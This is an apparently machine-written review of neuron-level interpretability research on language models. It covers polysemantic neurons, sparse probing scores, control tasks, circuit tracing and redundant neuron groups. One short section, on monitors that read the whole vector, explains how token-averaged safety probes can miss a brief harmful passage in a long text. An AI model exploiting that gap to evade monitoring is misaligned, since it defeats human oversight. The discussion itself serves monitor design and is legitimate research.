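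The matching also detects only features that both models represent with a single neuron. If two models spread the same feature over several neurons, the matching may miss it. The unmatched majority of neurons could therefore include some that jointly represent shared features, as well as some that are peculiar to one model.

### Whether neurons only look polysemantic

The strongest challenge to the usual account of polysemantic neurons is *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), by a researcher who helped establish that account. Cammarata argues that most neurons that look polysemantic follow a pattern he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one job and takes on related ones during training. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished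 neuron might think its triggers were unrelated.

Much of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier with some of the best-known polysemantic neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. After Cammarata made ordinary improvements to the architecture, without changing the model's size or training data, 99 to 100 percent were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than the neurons for unrelated things that superposition would predict.

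His evidence for language models is more preliminary. In the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job and another 7 percent have two related jobs. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a neuron with two unrelated jobs can count as two poles with one job each. The estimate also depends on how many weak activations he includes and what he counts as one job. Some of the multiple meanings per neuron that Liu and colleagues found could be related offshoots of one main job.

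Observers can miss what seemingly unrelated inputs have in common. A comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a hypothetical researcher who knows little thermodynamics and studies a direction that tracks entropy. The direction responds both when a system gets warmer and when two gases mix, so the researcher, not seeing that both raise entropy, concludes that it is polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a real case in a version of Llama 3.1 8B. One neuron activates both on text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and on text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the token "John" more likely. Among the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

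Cammarata and his colleagues at the AI company Goodfire take a more moderate position in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They conclude that most neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have one dominant role, but that some are genuinely polysemantic. Given a neuron's description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Predicting the strength of each activation was harder, and the descriptions work best where a neuron fires strongly.

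Dravid and colleagues' results only partly fit this view, because the neurons they matched became cleaner with size but the rest, a growing group, did not. Their measure covers only effects on the next token, so a neuron with one clear function could score poorly if it mainly affects later neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, gave a more complete and understandable explanation of AlexNet, an older image classifier, than neurons did. This contrasts with the evidence from InceptionV1, but it doesn't settle how clean newer models are, since Cammarata attributes much of the mess in InceptionV1 to its architecture.

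Even if nearly every neuron has one job, an explanation may need many neurons. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92 percent of the activations they tested to zero, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to that work, reports how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token when the same increase was allowed. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. These counts come from keeping the strongest activations in each layer, so a better way of choosing neurons could lower them.

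## How much better groups of neurons decode than single neurons

A researcher may need only one neuron to tell whether text is French, even though the model may need hundreds of thousands to predict text. To measure how much better groups of neurons decode than single neurons, researchers train one probe on the best single neuron and others on small sets of neurons or the whole activation vector, then compare the scores. This comparison measures the single-unit loss, whereas the MT study measured a pooling loss.

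The best single neuron does moderately worse than a group of 8 or 16 across broad collections of text properties. The gap is much larger for particular word pairs, and probably for false statements.

### Sparse probing

A sparse probe is a linear probe that can use at most k neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained these probes on the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested over 100 yes-or-no features, including parts of speech, the language of a passage, the programming language of source code and people's occupations.

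Choosing the k neurons is difficult because a layer of the largest model has 16,384 neurons, which form 134 million pairs and about 10²⁹ sets of eight, too many to try them all. The simplest method is to compare each neuron's average activation with and without the feature, and keep the k neurons with the largest differences. Another is to train a probe on many neurons with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and keep the neurons with the largest remaining weights. A third method, optimal sparse probing, searches for the provably best set, but Gurnee and colleagues stopped each search after a minute, often before it had finished. With every method, they then trained a new probe on the chosen neurons and tested it on new examples.

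They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a fifth of the examples have the feature, a probe that always answers yes has a precision of 0.2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.33. Averaged over all models and features, using the best layer for each, the scores were:

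| How the neurons were chosen | 1 neuron | 4 neurons | 8 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.690 | 0.755 |
| Difference in average activation | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.890 |
| Weights of a penalized probe | 0.818 | 0.882 | 0.906 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.884 | 0.902 |

One well-chosen neuron beat eight random ones. Going from one chosen neuron to eight added 0.058 with the first shortcut and 0.088 with the penalized probe. The first shortcut scores each neuron separately, so it can pick eight neurons that all respond to the same thing. The penalized probe selects neurons jointly, so its single neuron is slightly worse but its group of eight is better.

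Single neurons did best on properties of a whole passage, such as its language. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that activate almost only in French text, and one in Pythia 1B that activates on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Their probes used activations averaged over a passage, which can't distinguish a neuron for French from a neuron for French nouns, so they also checked the activations on individual tokens.

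For each of 21 compound words, such as "social security", the researchers collected 2,000 snippets ending in the compound and 8,000 in which one of its two words was paired with a different word. Many single neurons separated the two sets almost perfectly, but in a wider range of text they also activated on many unrelated phrases. The sum of three such neurons' activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed. Like the spike count in MT, this sum pools activity across neurons, but it works because the researchers picked three neurons that all activate on "social security" and otherwise activate on different phrases.

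Distinguishing true from false completions of factual statements took far more neurons. Small groups did poorly, and accuracy kept improving until the probe had about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90 percent in the best layer. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that even this probe detected a reaction to unexpected words rather than falsehood itself. Detecting word beginnings and endings also took large groups, perhaps because the vector for each token already contains this information before it reaches any neuron.

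In larger models, smaller groups of neurons were enough to identify programming languages and facts about people, but the number of neurons needed to identify parts of speech and compound words changed little.

A large gap in decoding performance between one neuron and several doesn't prove superposition. A probe for athletes may need five neurons because each responds to a different sport. A probe for living female soccer players may need three, one each for being alive, being female and playing soccer. In both cases, someone with an accurate description of each neuron could work out how to combine the neurons.

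### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated sparse probing on newer models with 113 classification tasks, covering sentiment, news headlines, factual recall, code, toxicity and other topics. They measured each probe by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUC was 0.883 with one neuron, 0.908 with four and 0.925 with 16. On average, then, one-neuron probes rank 11.7 percent of pairs wrongly and 16-neuron probes 7.5 percent, about a third fewer. Going from one neuron to 16 raised the average AUC from 0.877 to 0.919 in Gemma 3 4B and from 0.876 to 0.921 in Qwen 3 8B.

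Learned dictionaries did not close this gap. The average was 0.843 with one latent from a transcoder for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.911 with 16. Neurons also did better than latents in every other model tested.

The result was different for 1,500 common word pairs. In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, single neurons averaged 0.85 to 0.89, depending on the layer, and sets of eight averaged 0.98 to 0.99. Using eight neurons instead of one removed 84 to 92 percent of the ranking errors. In Qwen 3 4B, single neurons averaged about 0.95 and sets of eight reached 0.99. Even a neuron that detects a pair well almost never responds most strongly to that pair.

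The 113 tasks come from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which compared sparse autoencoder latents with whole activation vectors. The experiments mainly used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with activations taken from the residual stream at the last token of each text. Logistic regression and four other methods used the full vector, while the sparse autoencoder probes used logistic regression on 16 or 128 latents.

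Trying many probes and reporting the best test score exaggerates the benefit of having more kinds of probe. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues used separate validation data to choose a method for each task, then measured its test score. With plenty of training data, a sparse autoencoder probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including these probes among the options slightly lowered the average test score. They also gave no meaningful improvement when data was scarce or unbalanced. With incorrect training labels, which make validation scores unreliable, logistic regression did better than sparse autoencoder probes in a direct comparison.

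If a sparse autoencoder gathered each distributed feature into one latent, a few latents should have done especially well when training examples were scarce. However, Kantamneni and colleagues did not test MLP neurons, so subtracting Shabalin and Piotrowski's single-neuron scores from Kantamneni and colleagues' full-vector scores would mix different models, layers and kinds of activation.

The most striking result in favor of single units comes from *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which compared questions such as "Who was the president in 1989?" with versions that add the missing detail, such as "in Russia". At layer 14 of three models, probes on the full vector told the two apart with 90.7 to 97.1 percent accuracy. Probes on one coordinate in Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, and on three in Llama 3.1 8B, were nearly as accurate.

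These are coordinates of the residual stream, averaged over the question, rather than MLP neurons. The averaging also suggests a less interesting explanation. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that a few fixed residual coordinates take very large values, typically at the first token, whatever the text is about. Mistral 7B is one of the affected models. Coordinate 2070, which Zhang and colleagues identified in Mistral 7B, is one of two such coordinates in a model that the paper describes in detail.

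Suppose a coordinate is 300 at the first token and close to zero everywhere else. Its average is 30 over a 10-token question and 20 over a 15-token question, so the average reflects the question's length. Clarified questions are usually longer, so the coordinate could separate them from ambiguous ones without representing ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues' small probes also classified 89 to 98 percent of 1,000 trivia questions as clear, but trivia questions tend to be long too. Comparing ambiguous and clear questions of the same length would show whether the probes detect ambiguity or only length.

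For truthfulness, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier by Bürger and colleagues that uses the activations at layer 12 of Llama 3 8B. After some processing of the vector, it identified true and false statements with 94 percent accuracy. The scores for different kinds of feature are:

| Feature | Model and layer | Fewest units | More units | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
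| Over 100 features, including grammar, language and facts | Pythia, best layer | 1 neuron: F1 0.82–0.83 | 8 neurons: F1 0.89–0.91 | Gurnee and colleagues |
| 113 tasks, including topic and sentiment | Llama 3.1 8B, best layer | 1 neuron: AUC 0.883 | 16 neurons: AUC 0.925 | Shabalin and Piotrowski |
| 1,500 word pairs | Gemma 3 4B, first six layers | 1 neuron: AUC 0.85–0.89 | 8 neurons: AUC 0.98–0.99 | Shabalin and Piotrowski |
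| False completions | Pythia, best layer | Small sets: poor | 1,024 neurons: 90% | Gurnee and colleagues |
| Truth of statements | Llama 3 8B, layer 12 | No score | Whole vector: 94% | *Understanding Large Language Models* |
| Ambiguous questions | Mistral 7B, layer 14 | 1 residual coordinate: close to whole vector | Whole vector: 93–94% | Zhang and colleagues |

The first three rows stop at 8 or 16 neurons, so the gap between one neuron and a whole layer could be larger.

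### How the comparison can mislead

The best of thousands of neurons can score well by chance. Suppose no neuron in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B is related to the label. With 50 positive and 50 negative examples, each neuron's AUC still varies around 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. If the layer's 14,336 neurons vary independently, the best one will score about 0.73 on these examples. The best of all 458,752 neurons in the model will score about 0.77. On new examples, both should fall back to 0.5. With 1,000 examples of each kind, the best neuron in the layer would reach only about 0.55.

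Gurnee et al. and Shabalin and Piotrowski avoided this problem by choosing neurons on training data and scoring them on other data. But both reported the score from the layer that did best on the test data, which makes the averages somewhat too high for both single neurons and groups. Shabalin and Piotrowski also give two different single-neuron averages for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.883 and 0.856. A difference of a few hundredths may therefore be due to the procedure as much as the model.

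A probe on the whole vector has the opposite problem, because its many weights can fit chance patterns in the training set. Zhang and colleagues trained each probe on 800 examples, while the vectors in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 coordinates. With more coordinates than examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. Its score on new data may then be lower than the information in the vector would allow, which makes single units look better by comparison. Penalizing large weights reduces the problem.

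Kantamneni and colleagues found a case where the larger probe seems to have learned mistakes in the labels. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of the labels. On the disputed sentences, one latent agreed with the vote most often, followed by a probe on 128 latents. Logistic regression on the full vector agreed considerably less often than either. All three had about the same accuracy on the corrected dataset as a whole.

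Probes can also succeed by using a cue that merely correlates with the label. In a task of distinguishing human writing from ChatGPT's, a single latent reached an AUC of 0.82 although it fired mainly on punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a period, and the human texts in a space. The full-vector probe also responded most strongly to punctuation, so using more coordinates did not prevent reliance on this cue.

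Changing the test data can expose such shortcuts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but scored 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) similarly argues that models' representations of truthfulness depend on superficial resemblance.

The choice of negative examples can hide a neuron's other triggers. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that detected scientific paper titles with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which are too rare among the random tokens used as negative examples to lower the score much.

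### When neuron rankings disagree

The score of a small group depends on how researchers rank the units. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared three rankings of the 768 coordinates in the multilingual model M-BERT. (The paper calls these coordinates neurons, but they belong to the vectors that pass between layers.) They used grammatical tasks, such as identifying a word's number, gender or tense, in nine languages and three layers.

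One ranking used the weights of a linear probe. Another used a Gaussian probe, which models each coordinate's values with a bell curve, and added the most helpful coordinate at each step. The third used only the differences between average activations. All three rankings always shared more of their top 100 coordinates than the one or two expected by chance, but they often differed considerably.

Earlier studies had usually judged a ranking of neurons by the accuracy of the probe that produced it. Antverg and Belinkov combined each ranking with both probes, and also tried random and reversed rankings. In almost half of the 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer, the proper rankings beat random ones and random ones beat reversed ones, as expected. In the rest, one probe with a random or reversed ranking could outperform the other probe with its own best ranking. A good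 probe can therefore score highly even when the neurons are poorly chosen.

For small sets of coordinates, even the linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own. Using only the linear probe's ranking would therefore have underestimated how much information a few coordinates contain. The ranking by average activation tended to select coordinates that the model itself uses, although it was not the best ranking for probing.

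### Controls with random labels

An accurate probe may have memorized words instead of reading the property being studied. Hewitt and Liang proposed a control task to check for this. The researcher gives each word an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word appears. For example, "table" might always be in class A and "dogs" in class B. The labels have no connection to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by memorizing each word's label.

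Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For example, a hypothetical probe that scores 95 percent on the real task and 85 percent on the control has a selectivity of 10 points, while one that scores 92 and 60 has a selectivity of 32. The second probe is less accurate on the real task, but its accuracy is better evidence that the activations represent the grammatical property.

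Antverg and Belinkov found that the Gaussian probe was often more accurate than the linear one, particularly on small sets of neurons. Above a certain set size, however, it was consistently less selective, which suggests that it was memorizing. Memorizing helped most with parts of speech, because classes such as pronouns and determiners contain a few words that recur often.

This control doesn't suit tasks in which each text appears only once. For those, researchers can shuffle the labels among the examples and repeat the whole analysis many times, including the choice of neurons. The real score should be higher than nearly all the shuffled ones. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) used such a test on probes that distinguish three kinds of failure in medical answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe detected a real signal. Its accuracy was only 51.5 percent,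 but a random control scored 34.6 percent, and fewer than one shuffle in a thousand would be expected to do as well as the probe.

Neither control detects a misleading cue such as final punctuation. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to both punctuation and authorship, so the real score is still much higher than the shuffled one. To rule out a cue, researchers need test data in which the cue no longer correlates with the label.

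A different control compares neurons with random directions to test whether neurons are special. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the activations in the early layers of Pythia 1B by a random matrix, so that each new coordinate mixed all the neurons. The best 50 neurons identified compound words better than the best 50 mixtures did. The single-neuron scores therefore depend on how the model arranges its features, as well as on how many candidates there were to choose from.

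### Monitors that read the whole vector

A monitor that looks for one known problem, such as a request for help with a cyberattack, doesn't need a description of every neuron. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) compares several designs of probe for Google's Gemini models with classifiers that are themselves language models. The simplest design is a linear probe that scores each token and takes the average:

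score = (w · x₁ + w · x₂ + … + w · xₙ) / n

Here xⱼ is the activation vector at token j, and w contains one learned weight per coordinate. This method decodes the coordinates jointly to score each token, then averages the scores across tokens. Averaging can hide a short passage in a long text. If 20 tokens score 5 and the other 9,980 score 0, the average is 0.01. Other designs use a moving average that favors recent tokens, or learn how much weight to give each token.

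*Understanding Large Language Models* compares linear probes with multi-voxel pattern analysis, a method for decoding brain scans. In a typical scan, each measurement covers 27 cubic millimeters and averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of nerve cells. The decoder can use the pattern across these regions, but averaging removes the differences between cells within each region. A probe on a language model doesn't have this limitation.

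A probe can detect only the variable its designers chose in advance. Tools that translate activations into text are more flexible, because a researcher can ask open-ended questions about a vector. The survey by Barez and colleagues covers two such tools. With Patchscopes, the researcher replaces the vector at some token in a separate run of a language model with the vector being studied, and the surrounding prompt leads the model to express that vector's content in words. With LatentQA, the researcher also fine-tunes the model on pairs of questions and answers about inserted activations, so that it can answer new questions about other activations.

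Such a reader uses the whole vector and can pick up combinations that separate neuron descriptions would miss. But its answers can be fluent and wrong, and because it is a far more powerful decoder than a linear probe, even a correct answer may come from its own reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues give the extreme example of using GPT-3 as the probe. Given only the vectors for the input words, GPT-3 could identify almost any property of the text, whether or not the original model had computed that property.

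## Explanations of model behavior built from individual neurons

Probes show what a researcher can read from a group of neurons, but not which neurons produce the model's output. To find those, researchers change or remove neurons and measure the effect. For some simple behaviors, a few hundred neurons or fewer account for nearly the whole effect, and many of them have sensible descriptions. These results are the best case for explaining a language model neuron by neuron. But such experiments also show that this approach is weaker when several neurons have the same function, because removing any one of them can then change almost nothing.

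### Tracing a circuit

A circuit is a small set of units, and the connections between them, that accounts for one behavior of a model. Arora and colleagues traced circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". The researchers paired each sentence that had a singular subject with one that had a plural subject, and measured the model's preference as the difference between its scores for the two verb forms. For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs to find a circuit and 40 new pairs to test it.

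Ablating hundreds of thousands of neurons one by one would be slow, so they estimated each neuron's effect from its gradient, the rate at which the preference changes as the neuron's activation changes. The simplest estimate multiplies the gradient by the difference in activation between the two sentences. This estimate is inaccurate when the gradient isn't constant. Suppose the preference equals v², where v is the neuron's activation, and v is 0 in one sentence and 2 in the other. The gradient at v = 2 is 4, so the estimate is 4 × 2 = 8, but the preference changes by only 4. Integrated gradients, a common remedy, averages the gradient over several steps between 0 and 2. The average is 2, so the estimate becomes 2 × 2 = 4, which is correct.

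Integrated gradients is slow, and it is noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues got better results with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces each nonlinear operation with a linear one that gives the same result on the text being analyzed, so it needs only one gradient calculation. A gated neuron multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, much as v² multiplies v by itself, so RelP halves the neuron's gradient to avoid counting the effect twice.

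The highest-scoring neurons form the circuit. Two measures then show how good it is, where m is the average preference for the correct verb:

faithfulness = [m(all but the circuit ablated) − m(all ablated)] / [m(full model) − m(all ablated)]

completeness = [m(only the circuit ablated) − m(all ablated)] / [m(full model) − m(all ablated)]

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it supports the behavior. For example, if m is 4 in the full model, 0 with everything ablated, 3.6 with only the circuit left, and 0.8 with only the circuit ablated, then faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.2.

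With integrated gradients, circuits of MLP neurons needed somewhat more units than circuits of sparse autoencoder latents. With RelP, the two needed about the same number. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures, and about 100 could control the model's choice of verb. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP output instead of the activations.

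Agreement in template sentences is an easy case, so Arora and colleagues also traced questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. For that question they found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas, one for saying the name of a capital and one for saying "Austin". They multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in ways that fit the group's description. For example, when they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state.

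One neuron in layer 23, described as the word "is" in text about state capitals, had a large effect by itself. Changing its activation could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions about state capitals.

Even so, Arora and colleagues consider a reasonably comprehensive circuit too large for a person to interpret easily. The number of connections is a bigger problem than the number of neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons for verb agreement and keeping only the strongest connections, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80 percent faithfulness.

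### Neurons inside learned dictionaries

Transcoders, which are sparse learned replacements for MLP layers, are the main alternative to neurons for tracing circuits. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder latents are close copies of neurons. They compared weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They counted a latent as neuron-like if its input weights and output direction both had a similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron.

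Two thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, neuron-like latents made up 5.9 percent of the transcoder dictionary in the smallest model and 37.1 percent in the largest. But they fired more than ten times as often as other latents, so they accounted for 58 to 83 percent of all latent activations. At the same depth, they also accounted for more than half of activations in most of the other transcoders. Their share of activations was much lower in early layers.

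The remaining latents seem less trustworthy. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values, and counted the latents that appeared in both. With about 32,000 latents, 9,800 recurred, and 7,600 of those were neuron-like. With a million latents, only 22,000 recurred, and about half were neuron-like. They also compared how a transcoder and the real MLP layer respond to small changes in their input. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3, as did the neuron-like latents alone. The other latents alone scored about 0.05.

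However, the number of neuron-like latents depends on how the transcoder is initialized. Starting training from the neurons' own directions instead of random ones raised the share of latents whose input weights resembled a neuron's from 11 to 92 percent, and the transcoder reached the same loss faster. Training can therefore produce very different dictionaries that score about equally well, which is a reason to prefer units already in the model.

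Neurons also reproduce the model's predictions well. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most strongly activated neurons in each layer and compared the resulting predictions with the original ones, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p(token) ln[p(token) / q(token)]

Here p is the original probability of each possible next token and q is its probability after the change. The divergence is 0 if the probabilities stay the same. If the model was certain of one token and now gives it a probability of 0.5, the divergence is 0.69.

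Pruning alone worked badly. But after the researchers trained one matrix W per layer to correct the pruned output, the divergence fell below that of transcoders. The correction doesn't replace the neurons with new units, because

W(a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …) = a₁(Ww₁) + a₂(Ww₂) + …

Each neuron keeps its activation, and only its output vector changes. The new vectors can partly make up for the pruned neurons, so the result doesn't show that those neurons were useless.

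Transcoders still reconstructed the MLP output more accurately. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that part of what transcoders learn has little effect on the model's behavior. On another measure, of how much of a prediction a traced circuit accounts for, neurons did worse than one family of transcoders but not another.

One of their case studies resembles the recordings from MT. Researchers at Anthropic had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents its position in a line of text with a set of features, each most active at certain character positions. In Gemma 3 4B, seven of eight such latents closely followed the tuning curve of a single neuron. Each neuron is easy to describe, but determining when a line should break requires the whole set.

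### Where single neurons are less clear

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how well an automated judge could distinguish the texts that activate different units. The judge did about as well on neurons as on transcoder latents when the texts came from each unit's highest activations, but noticeably worse on neurons when the texts came from the whole range of activations. A latent that resembles a neuron typically fires only a third as often as that neuron, so it seems to keep the clearer part of the neuron's activity and drop the rest.

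The difference is clearest for common word pairs. The neuron that best detects a pair almost never activates most strongly on that pair, whereas a transcoder latent's strongest activation was on the right pair in 75.6 percent of cases.

A neuron can have a high AUC for a word pair and still activate most strongly on other text, because any particular word pair is rare. The neurons' average AUC was 0.988, so on average about 1.2 percent of other examples activate a neuron more strongly than an occurrence of its pair does. If that rate held in ordinary text, a million tokens in which the pair appeared 10 times would contain about 12,000 other tokens that outrank a typical occurrence. A description based on the neuron's strongest activations would therefore never mention the pair, even though the neuron helps to detect it.

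Having more neurons may reduce the problem. Gemma 4 26B-A4B has far more neurons in each layer because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small MLPs (experts). Its neurons responded most strongly to the right pair in 20.1 percent of cases.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found a concept that no single neuron represented cleanly. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 become active, none of them specific to red. Transcoder latents that combined two to four neurons responded specifically to red. Separate descriptions of the three neurons would each list red among several other meanings, and a reader would have to notice that red is the meaning they share.

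Tigges and colleagues think such cases are less of an obstacle if researchers describe what a neuron does instead of what the texts that activate it most have in common. For each neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped the times it fires by these connections. From these groups, they found that most neurons have one dominant role. Neurons had most of their influence in the top and bottom 3 percent of their activation range.

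To test a description, the researchers removed a neuron and put back the activations that a language model predicted from the description alone. For strong activations, this repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. They also used descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The model's measured sparsity depends partly on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92 percent of activations but left intact a shared expert that processes every token. inneratom-ai calculates that the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons when the shared expert is included. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12 percent for the same rise in loss.

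Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose single neurons without any labeled examples, using the texts that activated them, their descriptions and their effects on the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than trained classifiers. They steered a model's behavior about as well as trained methods did.

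### Searching for groups of neurons

Arora and colleagues chose a behavior and then looked for its neurons. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) first looked for neurons that work together and then asked what they do. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on 10 million prompts and used gradients to find the five neurons in each layer that most influenced the predicted token. They then linked neurons that appeared together more often than their separate frequencies would predict, divided the resulting network into groups with a clustering algorithm, and kept groups of up to 128 neurons.

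They tested these groups on 10 million new prompts. To explain a prediction in a given set of layers, a group had to pass three tests:

- Ablating the group changes the prediction, with a KL divergence of at least 0.7.
- Ablating all the other MLP neurons in those layers leaves the prediction nearly unchanged, with a divergence of at most 0.2.
- Ablating all the MLP neurons in those layers changes the prediction, with a divergence of at least 0.7.

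Without the last test, a group could pass the second one only because the layers didn't matter. The researchers exempted 17 neurons that are important on more than a fifth of all prompts, leaving them active in the last two tests.

On 10.3 percent of the new prompts, at least one group passed all three tests in at least one layer. On 3.3 percent, a single group passed in 12 or more layers, and on 6.7 percent, a group of at most 16 neurons was enough to pass. As a baseline, Shilov and colleagues randomly swapped neurons between groups within each layer. In a smaller comparison, the shuffled groups explained 2.9 percent of prompts, while the real groups explained 9.9 percent. Some shuffled groups may have passed because one important neuron was enough.

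"Explain" has a limited meaning here, because the other layers and all the attention blocks keep working normally. The behaviors are also mostly simple. Of the prompts covered by groups that a language model classified, 31 percent involved common phrases such as "each other", 20 percent involved suppressing a particular token, 19 percent formatting, 15 percent grammar, and only 3 percent retrieval and computation.

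For the other 90 percent of prompts, the search found no small group that passes. Some of these predictions may depend on many neurons at once. The method could also have missed small groups, since it covers only the last token of the prompt and puts each neuron in only one group each time it divides the network.

### Six neurons for words after "an"

One of the groups, made up of six neurons in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues tested it on 8,000 prompts ending in "an". Removing all six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons had almost no effect on most prompts. After "Diagnostic services play an", for example, removing the group changed the model's top prediction from "essential" to "crucial".

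Removing all of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers except the six and four of the exempt ones gave a median divergence of only 0.05. Removing the six as well gave 3.15, less than the 4.99 from removing the six alone. The other neurons in those layers therefore seem to push the prediction the wrong way when the six are missing.

The researchers then tried all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the group had passed the tests. They kept the other neurons in the six layers ablated, apart from the exempt ones, so only members of the group could replace one another within those layers. The average divergences from the original prediction included:

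| Neurons left in the group | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 only | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 only | about 0.2 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

Removing all six neurons raises the divergence by 4.50, but removing any one of them raises it by at most about 0.01. A researcher who tested the neurons one at a time would therefore conclude that none of them matters. The clearest example is the layer-14 neuron, which by itself eliminates 86 percent of the 4.50 increase, even though removing it has almost no effect when the other five remain.

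Redundancy is also why a circuit needs both a faithfulness and a completeness score. The neurons in layers 5 and 14 reproduce the whole group's behavior almost perfectly, so someone who checked only whether they were sufficient might not look for other neurons. But with that pair removed, the other four neurons still eliminate 87 percent of the increase.

Shilov and colleagues call this pattern redundant voting, but not every group of neurons shows it. Another group, of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27, copies a name from earlier in the text. In a passage about malware disguised as "Delta.exe", the model should repeat "Delta", but without the group it predicts "location". Removing a single neuron in layer 23 from this group raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so testing neurons one at a time would easily find that neuron.

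### Why removing one neuron can mislead

The effect of removing one neuron can depend on the others. In two made-up networks, neurons A and B both have activation 1. In the first, the output is A + B, capped at 1, so either neuron is enough and removing one changes nothing. In the second, the output is A × B, so both are necessary and removing one reduces the output to 0.

| Neurons removed | Loss if output is A + B, capped at 1 | Loss if output is A × B |
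|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

The pair is equally important in both networks, but the losses from removing each neuron separately add up to 0 in one network and 2 in the other. Single ablations therefore understate the importance of neurons that can replace each other and overstate the importance of neurons that only work together. A researcher has to remove neurons both separately and together to tell the two cases apart.

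Gradients can fail in the same way. In the capped network, A + B is 2, so a slight change in either neuron leaves the output at 1 and both gradients are zero. The search for groups starts from gradients, so it could miss a group whose neurons are perfectly redundant with each other. It did find the "an" group, whose neurons are only partly redundant.

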